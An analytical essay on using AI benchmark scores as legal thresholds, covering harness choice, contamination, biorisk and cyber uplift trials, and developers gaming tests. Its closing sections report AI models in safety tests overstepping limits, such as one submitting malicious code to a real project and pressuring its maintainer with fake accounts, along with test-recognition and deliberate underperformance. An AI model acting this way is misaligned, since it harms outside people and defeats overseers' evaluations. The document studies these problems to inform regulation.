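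The choice of harness, the software that surrounds a model during a test, can affect its score far more than sampling error does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number first-time human players need. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tests some models with two harnesses. Its standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. The "provider adapter" also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses a long conversation so that it can continue.

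| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the others from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Each pair shows the best result with each harness. At the same "high" reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapter. The adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 against $41,000, so the higher score didn't come from spending more on the model.

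Suppose a law set a limit of 80 percent on ARC-AGI-3. With the standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 would be over the limit at 81.2 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra would be well under it. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra would have a perfect score. If the law didn't name the harness, whoever ran the test could determine the result by choosing one.

A model's score can change greatly after release. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history. The Decoder, a news site, gives the new score as 38.3 percent. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues then raised it to 95.4 percent with a harness that has the model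 write each game's rules as a computer program, test them and plan with them. They did not change the model, but they used more reasoning effort to rerun the games where it scored below 80 and kept the better result, which helped. They could also study the public games while designing the harness. These advantages are unlikely to explain most of the rise from 13.3 to 95.4 percent.

François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, told The Decoder that using different settings for different companies raises "a potential parity issue", but found it acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. This works for a leaderboard, where readers can look at both numbers, but a legal limit has to use one of them. A standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, and Hobbhahn and colleagues say they need only relative differences between models, so they don't ask for the best possible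 tools. But a limit meant to prevent harm should reflect what a determined user, who won't stick to the standard harness, could get out of the model.

Bad elicitation usually makes a model look less capable than it is. In the experiment behind the European formula, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 came third from bottom with a score of −2.66 because it kept reaching its output limit before answering. DeepSeek-V3, from the same company, scored 1.83. The difference is about 35 times GPT-4o's standard error. Hobbhahn and colleagues pointed out the fault themselves and described the experiment as a proof of concept. Their published table also shows Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scoring 73 percent on the hardest MATH problems and GPT-4o scoring 48 percent, which can't be right. They had estimated a few missing results statistically, and this may be one of them.

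A low score shows only that the model did badly in the setup the testers tried. A breath reading describes a driver at one moment, and later discoveries don't change how much alcohol was in the driver's blood. But users can find better prompts and tools for an AI model for as long as they have access to it, so a model that scored below a limit in June may exceed it in July without any change to the model.

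OpenAI handles part of this problem in its safety document for GPT-5.6 by showing a curve of results at different levels of reasoning effort instead of a single score. The curve is more informative, but a regulator setting a limit would still have to choose which effort level to use. On ARC-AGI-3, that choice could decide whether a model exceeds the limit. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6 percent at medium effort and 62.7 percent at the maximum.

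### Once, usually or every time

Testers can count success in several ways, even with the questions and the setup fixed. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and close variants of it.

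The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, and they solved every question family when one success was enough. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8 percent, and the best of them reached 92.4 percent. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

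Some of the drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 97 percent chance on each try gets four in a row right only 89 percent of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the benchmark probably makes models look less reliable than they are on everyday easy questions. It still shows that two models with nearly the same ordinary score can differ in reliability. The same thing happened on 25 harder problems in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*. The ranges of uncertainty around the first scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol overlapped, but Astra solved all 25 problems in every run, while Sol solved only 16 in all three of its runs.

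The harm determines which count a limit should use. A hacker who can see at once whether an attack has worked can keep trying, so one success is enough. If a model has a 20 percent chance of solving a hacking problem, and each try is independent, it has an 89 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. It therefore mattered that xAI's draft gave a 30 percent ceiling for Cybench without specifying the number of attempts. Consistency matters more when a novice follows laboratory instructions and can't tell which step is wrong, or when a model has to complete a long series of steps unchecked.

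### Questions the model has already seen

Benchmark questions and their answers often end up on the internet, and then in the training data for new models. A model can then reproduce an answer from that data without being able to work it out. Unlike poor elicitation, this makes the score too high. If Mistral Large reproduced the answers to ten leaked GPQA-diamond questions this way, its score in the European formula would rise by about 0.1, which would take it over the cut-off.

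Alcohol left in the mouth inflates a breath reading in a similar way, but the operator can wait for it to evaporate, whereas waiting doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Testers can instead compare a model's results on public and unpublished questions. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. The model or its developers may have learned something from the public games, but the unpublished games may also be harder. To separate these two explanations, ARC Prize would need to know that both sets were equally difficult for a model that had seen neither.

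Hidden questions may not be enough either. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, concluded that the reasoning of leading models still depended on how well their training covered the subject, and that this had created new forms of contamination. A model could do well on a question it has never seen because it was trained on thousands like it. The score would then reflect real ability on that type of question but exaggerate how well the model handles unfamiliar problems.

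Keeping questions secret also makes it harder for others to check the result. Hobbhahn and colleagues want benchmarks to be public if companies test their own models, and suggest that the regulator could also keep some hidden questions. They would forbid companies from training on the test questions, whether to raise a score or deliberately lower it. Kelly and colleagues released about a fifth of their questions and kept the rest private.

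### What could calibrate a benchmark?

A laboratory can check a breath machine with vapour of known strength, which a chemist can prepare from measured amounts of alcohol and water. If the vapour is equivalent to 0.08 percent and the machine reads 0.09, the machine is wrong. Nobody can prepare an AI model of known capability for checking a benchmark, because the only way to find out what a model can do is to test it.

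The nearest substitute is a reference model. A regulator could keep a fixed copy of one and have every tester run it before testing anything new. If the reference model had always scored about 44 percent on GPQA-diamond and then scored 20 percent, the tester would know to look for a fault. The regulator would need a model it could download, because a developer can change a model it hosts. OpenAI notes in its GPT-5.6 document that its comparison figures for older models come from recent versions and may differ slightly from those it published earlier.

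A reference model can show that two laboratories run a test in the same way, but not that the test brings out everything a newer model can do. The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness could give repeatable results for an old model while discarding the reasoning that GPT-6 Astra relied on. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest giving companies exact testing software, and replacing a company's result with the regulator's if the regulator gets a substantially better one using the company's stated method. This would catch careless testing but not a poor method, so the regulator would also have to try other methods.

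Calibration also needs a scale that stays the same from year to year. The European formula lacks one, because its multipliers and constant come from the averages and spreads of 33 particular models. If the regulator recalculated them with newer models, 0.99 would represent a different level of ability. The ADeLe Team, which published an alternative in *Nature* in 2026, makes the same criticism of this whole family of methods. These methods miss any ability that every model in the group has, or that none has, because it can't explain the differences between the models.

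The team's own method uses written criteria to rate how much each question demands of 18 abilities, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of a science. Testers can then see at what level of demand a model begins to fail, and the levels don't change when a new model comes out. The team also used the results to predict which unfamiliar questions a model would get right. When the team compared a question the model had answered correctly with one it hadn't, the predictions rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This held for types of task the team had left out when fitting the predictions. The method is promising, but it depends on experts' criteria rather than a physical quantity, and the 15 models tested were all from the generation of OpenAI's o1 or earlier. The team is asking for help with a newer version.

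Human performance can also provide a fixed point. ARC Prize sets the difficulty of its games by testing them on people, and found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. That comparison will keep its meaning as models improve. For dangerous abilities, the natural reference group would be experts, and xAI's draft listed experts' scores beside some of its ceilings. To make the comparison fair, testers would have to specify the experts' conditions as carefully as the model's, including how much time the experts had and what they could look up.

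## Does a high benchmark score mean a real hazard?

Crash studies showed legislators roughly how dangerous driving is at each alcohol level. For a benchmark, the equivalent question is how well a score forecasts the outcome it stands for, which is called its predictive validity. A university can check its entrance exam's predictive validity by comparing applicants' marks with the degrees they later earn. To check an AI threshold this way, researchers would need models with a range of scores and a record of the serious harm each had helped cause.

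Catastrophes are too rare to show whether high benchmark scores predict them. If an event happens randomly at a steady rate, three years without one are compatible with a true rate of about one a year. Hazard also depends on more than the model. A company can offer the same model, with the same score, to a few vetted laboratories or to anyone who wants to download it and remove the safeguards. An attacker also needs materials, equipment, practical skill and enough time to work without getting caught.

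Researchers therefore study uplift, which they can measure. They give some people an AI model and others only the internet, and compare how well the two groups do. This can show whether high benchmark scores correlate with uplift. There is much less evidence on whether uplift leads to harm.

### The virology test

Biology has the most evidence. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is one of the three public benchmarks that AI companies use most often for biological risk, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025). xAI's 2025 draft proposed a ceiling of 15 percent on this test. The VCT has 322 questions, many with images, about practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as working out why an experiment failed. Its developers at SecureBio chose questions about methods that have both peaceful and harmful uses, and left out openly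 hazardous material.

Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative than WMDP and LAB-Bench, which were also in xAI's draft. They compare many WMDP questions to a science quiz. In the ProtocolQA part of LAB-Bench, models must find errors planted in published procedures, but an attacker could just look up the correct version.

VCT scores look low because the marking is strict. A model has to pick every correct statement and no wrong ones from a list of four to ten. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right about once in 16 tries, and a ten-statement question about once in 1,000. Virologists who could use the internet averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities.

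METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 percent of the virologists by early 2025. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0 percent and beat every expert who had taken the test, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done. Some developers leave out the questions with images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this and warns readers not to treat its results as scores on the full test.

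### Novices at a computer

A model that answers virology questions well may still be little help to someone who knows no virology. Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 could program, and most did a single longer task, either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

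AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with a 95 percent range from 2.63 to 6.87. Zhang and colleagues describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate, but it is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or about three and a half times. The difference was larger on the VCT:

| Who answered | VCT score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% |
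| Virologists with the internet | 22.2% |
| Novices with AI models from 2025 | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.5 alone, April 2026 | 52.0% |

AI-assisted novices also outscored the experts on a similar test about dangerous pathogens, by 41.3 to 31.0 percent, but scored lower than the experts on one about general laboratory methods.

The VCT result comes from at most ten novices, all of whom knew when they were using AI, and the outcome was another benchmark score. The trial shows that a person can get good answers from a model and write them down, but it doesn't show that they could do the laboratory work. The models often scored higher alone than the novices who were using them, so some of the benefit was lost even in answering the questions.

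One task showed no uplift. The AI group scored 53.4 percent, compared with 58.2 percent for the internet group. Mistakes in setting up the task make these figures less reliable, but a small effect is unsurprising because everyone who attempted it had received the main research paper on the subject and so already had the useful information.

### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave them either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. Between June and August 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that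 model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Because so few people succeeded, the 95 percent range for AI's effect is wide, from cutting the success rate to a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6.

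Other results favoured AI slightly. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. More people in the AI group than in the internet group also completed each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

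A trial of this size could easily have missed a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the researchers would have had a 36 percent chance of detecting it. They had planned for far more successes, and the experts and professional forecasters they consulted expected 27 percent of the AI group to finish.

The trial is more informative about very large effects. If AI had raised the odds of success by as much as it did in the computer-based trial, about 23 percent of the AI group would have finished, but the 95 percent range for that share only reaches about 17 percent. AI therefore probably helped less in the laboratory than in the computer-based trial, though the two trials used different people and tasks.

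### Why the laboratory results were worse

Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overstate how useful models are to novices because experts write the questions. Unlike an expert, a novice may not know what to ask and may miss a bad answer. In their trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

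This explanation relies on tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up through practice and find hard to put into words. If this is the main obstacle, better models may not help much. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans offer a different explanation. They read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice.

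Their best evidence comes from a task in which participants had to choose materials and a method before starting any handwork. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, so most seemed to have failed at the handwork. But the laboratory notebooks showed that many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. Up to 41 percent of those 29 succeeded, compared with 21 percent of the original 56. The 29 may have been more capable to begin with, so better advice might not have brought the others up to the same rate.

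According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They think a new trial could find more uplift. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals count too much on attackers being inexperienced.

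A regulator therefore can't use the 2025 trial to judge how much current models help. But the trial did give later trials a baseline by measuring how often novices succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about. It also tested whether a model's score above expert level meant that novices could do the work with its help, since o3, one of the models in the trial, had outscored nearly all the virologists. A limit set at expert level would have classed o3 as dangerous when researchers could not detect that such models helped novices finish the work.

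Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia has a $3.4 million grant to study how well scores "predict what a person can actually do with a model", according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. His team plans to have about 150 students write or correct laboratory procedures with AI or a web search. Professional scientists will then carry them out using harmless organisms, without knowing who wrote which. This design separates the quality of the advice from the skill of the person following it, which the 2025 trial could not do.

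Time is a bigger obstacle to more trials than cost. METR estimates that the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, more than the estimated $0.4 million for the VCT but less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Companies released four leading models while the trial was running. METR proposes a large trial about every six months to check whether benchmark scores still mean what people take them to mean.

### Expert answers, but little uplift

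Amazon ran the largest of these trials on a model it had not yet released. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, using the model or an ordinary search engine. Nobody carried out any part of a plan. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI, and separately rated how good the model's instructions were.

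| Type of weapon | Instructions rated expert-level or better | Uplift that met Amazon's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

An improvement counted only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revisions of old ones. The quality of the instructions passed Amazon's 10 percent threshold in all four areas, but only one area showed uplift. The chemical and radiological figures are almost the same, so a limit on instruction quality would have given the same result for both. Gupta and colleagues concluded that expert-level instructions no longer distinguish a model that gives uplift from one that doesn't. After Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters, repeat tests found no uplift above the thresholds.

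Uplift also depends on who is using the model. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In 2026, Anthropic ran a test with 33 biologists with doctoral-level training as part of its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. Those with AI scored 0.64 on planning tasks and those with only the internet 0.37, though the graders found none of the plans fully workable. A single VCT score doesn't reflect differences between users, since the same model may help a trained biologist a lot and a beginner only a little.

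Estimates of how much harm uplift would cause rest mostly on expert judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters asked to imagine a future trial showing fivefold uplift linked that result to twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently expected other obstacles to offset much of the uplift. No outbreak data exist to test their forecast.

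### Hacking contests and real attacks

Cybench, the hacking benchmark in xAI's draft, consists of capture-the-flag challenges. The organisers hide a string of text, the flag, in a system with a deliberate weakness, and the model has to retrieve it. The model can rely on there being a weakness and is not penalised for noisy methods. Someone attacking a company's network has to find a way in, move between machines and avoid notice, and may find no usable weakness. Practice networks that imitate a company's systems test more of these skills, but they are less realistic if nobody is defending them.

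This comparison suggests that capture-the-flag scores overstate the danger, but recent attacks suggest that they can also understate it. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. The centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

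None of this would show up in a model's score. A cheap open model usually scores below the leading ones, but an attacker can run it against thousands of targets without a company watching. A resold account doesn't change the model's score, but it gives access to someone the developer might have turned away. The target's defences also matter, since an attack that fails against an up-to-date system may succeed against a neglected one. A threshold that covers only the most advanced models, like the proposed European formula, would probably miss the cheap models used in these attacks.

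Cyberattacks, at least, happen often enough for researchers to count. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate was about eight times higher in October, and many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. With enough cases like these, researchers could in principle draw something like the crash-risk curve for alcohol. But they would need to know which model each attacker used, and attackers have no reason to leave that information behind.

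### Test scores and paid work

The gap between tests and practice also appears in harmless tasks. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2's score as 41.3 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores about 21 percent, although it reached 99.9 percent on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 with the more favourable software. Someone who knew only the puzzle score would badly overestimate how much paid work the model could do.

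But the best score on the index was 2.5 percent when the index came out in October 2025. Models were improving on ordinary benchmarks over the same period, so those scores did indicate the direction of practical ability, but they were a poor guide to its level. That is a serious weakness for setting a legal limit, which has to be at a particular level.

The index may also understate how useful a model is to a criminal. An agent fails a project if its work is slightly worse than a professional's, while a fraudulent email or malicious code only has to work on some of its targets. And the agents worked alone, whereas uplift comes from a person and a model working together.

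### Scores that rise together

The best argument for using scores is that they agree with one another, as they mostly did in the experiment behind the European formula. METR also notes that scores appear highly correlated across fields. A model that does well in mathematics and programming will probably do well on a new virology test too, so a regulator can learn something about dangers that have no benchmark yet.

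Agreement between tests doesn't establish that any of them predicts harm. Suppose virology scores have a correlation of 0.7 with general ability, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and general ability has a correlation of 0.7 with uplift. If general ability is the only thing connecting virology scores with uplift, their correlation is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. Without that assumption, it can lie anywhere within

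ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

where a and b are the two known correlations. Here the range runs from −0.02 to 1. Two fairly strong links are therefore compatible with no relationship at all between the score and uplift.

Release dates can also distort the link between scores and harm. Newer models score higher on almost everything, and more people use AI each year, so scores will rise alongside nearly anything else that is growing, including cyberattacks. The Grand Rapids team dealt with a similar problem by comparing drivers at the same hour and place. Researchers could compare models released at about the same time, but that would leave few models and a narrow range of scores.

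### What a low score rules out

According to Ho and Berg, poor results on biology benchmarks are a good sign that a model adds little risk, while good results are "highly ambiguous". A model that can't answer questions about laboratory problems is unlikely to guide a novice through them, but a model that can answer them may still fail to help the novice finish the work.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 1,000 models give dangerous uplift. Of these, 95 score above the experts, and so do 450 of the 900 harmless models. A model that scores below the experts then has about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, and one that scores above them has a 17 percent chance, compared with 10 percent across all models. A low score is much more informative than a high one, but only while some models still get low scores. If all 1,000 models beat the experts, a high score leaves the estimate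 at 10 percent.

That is roughly what has happened in biology. METR says companies could once cite scores below expert level to help rule out risk, but can no longer do so with most biology benchmarks. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not established that the model was dangerous, but could no longer clearly rule it out. Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified, although they did not think existing tests gave strong evidence that AI could help amateurs make biological weapons.

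Low scores can also be falsely reassuring, most obviously when a model refuses to answer. In SecureBio's tests, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of the questions about dangerous pathogens. If refusals count as wrong answers, it scored below 10 percent, and novices with internet access scored about 10 percent. On the questions it answered, it did better than GPT-5.5, which scored 64.7 percent. Those few questions may have been easier than the rest, but the refusals probably hid a lot of knowledge.

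People can also get more out of a model than it produces alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial scored 27.8 percent with AI, while the best model scored 21.1 percent by itself. A few participants had found the questions online, which may explain part of the difference. On most other tests the models did better without the novices, so this problem is less common than refusal.

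A low score is most useful when the feared harm requires a rare ability and the test measures that ability in a model whose refusals have been removed. Designing a new pathogen may require such an ability, but routine cyberattacks don't, because models far from the best can still make them cheaper.

Benchmark scores give no reassurance about abilities that nobody has tested. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks with the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice for advanced models. On average, 61.6 percent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up, and another 31.2 percent concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI without help.

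The choice of benchmarks exaggerates the gap. Two of the six, one on general knowledge and one on social bias, supplied 89 percent of the questions, and Prandi and colleagues left out programming tests and specialist ones such as the VCT. But they did include the kind of general benchmark that regulators find easiest to use, because developers already report the results. Scores on these six benchmarks would not show whether a model can copy itself to another computer.

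## What happens to a measure once a legal consequence depends on it?

When people gain or lose by a measure, they look for ways to change its value, and it becomes a worse guide to what it used to indicate. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who pointed out in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once governments use them for control. Goodhart was writing about British monetary policy, but the same can happen to any proxy whose value people can change without changing what it is meant to indicate.

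Breath alcohol has remained a good measure even though legal penalties depend on it. A driver may be able to lower a reading from 0.089 to 0.079 by hyperventilating, but an operator is usually watching, and nobody can redesign the way alcohol passes from their blood into their breath. The surest way to get a low reading is to drink less before driving, which is what lawmakers wanted.

An AI developer has much more control over its test result than a driver does. It builds the model, often runs the test, and sometimes chooses which test to run. Companies normally compete for high scores, but when crossing a capability threshold has legal consequences, they have a reason to score below it.

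### Training towards or away from a test

If a developer leaves dangerous virology out of the training data, its model may score lower because it knows less. The limit has then worked, just as it does when a driver drinks less. But if the developer trains the model to do badly on the test questions, the score falls while users may still be able to get the dangerous knowledge out of the model.

Training can also raise a score where the law rewards a high one. If a company has to show that its model refuses dangerous questions, it could train the model on the test questions until it passed. The score would then be weak evidence of how the model handles other dangerous questions.

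Hobbhahn and colleagues expect statistical analysis or whistleblowers to expose any company that breaks their proposed ban on training on the test questions. The regulator could also use hidden questions to check for violations.

Problems withheld from a developer can help show whether it trained its models on the test. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and has access to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the first version of Tier 4, the hardest level. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, keeps the other 20 to itself. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it could see, its models should have done better on those. But Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 it didn't, and found no evidence of over-fitting. A later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved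 25 percent of the first group and 55 percent of the second, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

If a high score had brought legal burdens, a regulator might have found this pattern suspicious, because a developer that trained its model to fail the questions it had seen would produce the same result. OpenAI had no reason to do that, and the 20 held-out problems may be easier. With so few problems, the gap between the two percentages has a standard error of about 14 points, so this check can detect only gross cheating. A regulator could improve it by using more hidden questions and first running other companies' models on both sets to see whether the sets are equally hard.

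### Weak elicitation

A developer can also test a model badly without changing the model itself. Honest testers do this by accident, and an outsider may be unable to tell the two cases apart. Hobbhahn and colleagues think developers are unlikely to do it deliberately on question-and-answer benchmarks, because the benchmark instructions specify most details of the test. They consider it easier on tests where a model uses tools to work through a long task.

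Their main remedy, replacing the company's result with the regulator's better one, corrects the score and removes the company's unfair advantage, but adds no penalty. Drink-driving law is harsher. In Britain, a driver who fails to give a proper breath sample without a reasonable excuse commits a separate offence, with penalties similar to those for being over the limit. Without that offence, any driver who expected a high reading would have a reason to blow too weakly to give a proper sample.

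An AI law could likewise penalise a company for not making a serious effort to bring out what its model can do. Someone would then have to judge whether the effort was serious, so a limit that looked like a rule would depend partly on a standard.

### Choosing the favourable version

A benchmark can have different versions and be run in different ways. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists several possible reasons why Epoch AI's early FrontierMath results differed from OpenAI's, including better software, more computation and a different set of problems (OpenAI used 180 and Epoch AI used 290). None of these choices is dishonest, but a company allowed to make them after seeing the results can choose the score it prefers.

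A company can lower a model's score substantially just by choosing which test result to report. If it runs five equally fair and independent versions of the European formula's tests, each with a standard error of 0.13, the lowest result will on average be about 0.15 below the model's true level. A model with a true level of 1.10 would usually get a lowest result under the cut-off of 0.99, even though every result was genuine. The law can prevent this by requiring the company to name the version before it runs the test.

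The choice of test can matter even more. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether models stay within their instructions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48 percent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In simulated hacking exercises, Sol tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 7 percent of runs, and Astra did so in 32 percent.

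The two tests use different tasks, and Astra's result in the AISI exercises is hard to interpret for reasons discussed below. But even if OpenAI did not design its test to favor Astra, a law that let the company choose the test could clear a model that another reasonable test would have flagged.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors define the tests themselves instead of checking tests the company selected. They also want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. These proposals address the choice of test better than a ban on particular tricks would, provided the auditors don't depend on the company for their next contract.

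### Does reputation keep scores honest?

Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that companies have a natural reason to avoid low scores, because customers will take a low score to mean a poor model. The argument has some merit, since a company that markets its model as the most capable in the world would find it hard to tell a regulator that the model is mediocre. OpenAI, for example, advertised near-perfect or perfect scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI-3 and the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench when it announced GPT-6 Astra.

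The argument is much weaker for a company close to the threshold, because the harm to its reputation grows with the size of the drop in score, while the extra legal duties end as soon as the score falls below the threshold. Suppose a model scores 1.02 on the European formula, just above the example cut-off. Two fewer correct answers on GPQA-diamond would put it below 0.99. No customer would notice that drop of one percentage point on one benchmark, but it could spare the company all the extra duties of the higher class.

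Concern for reputation also discourages low scores only when customers want the ability being tested. Few people choose an AI model for its knowledge of virology, so a company's model could score badly on the Virology Capabilities Test without the company losing many sales, and the company might even advertise the result as a sign of safety.

A company can also protect its reputation by using better software for the score it publishes for customers than for the one it files with the regulator. But the regulator can compare the two scores, and a large difference would be a good reason to repeat the test. Reputation is therefore more useful as a source of evidence than as a deterrent.

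### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently in a test even though its developer never asked it to. AISI (2026) began investigating this after an incident in its own tests in July 2026. It had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the real internet. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

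Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated exercises without internet access and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

This looks like a huge improvement, but the newer Anthropic models were also far more likely than Mythos 5 to raise the possibility that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the newer models would behave better in real work or had become better at spotting the test, and both may be true.

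Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89 percent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in its reasoning that its tools' responses were fabricated. A model that treats everything around it as fake may do things it would not do to real people, so the 32 percent figure may be too high as a forecast. But in the original incident, Mythos 5 described a real maintainer as a simulated persona and attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since models can be wrong about whether they are in one.

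The AISI experiments measured conduct, so they don't show that any model deliberately gives wrong answers to keep its capability score down. If a model did this, testers would find it harder to notice than a change in conduct, because a deliberately wrong answer looks like ignorance.

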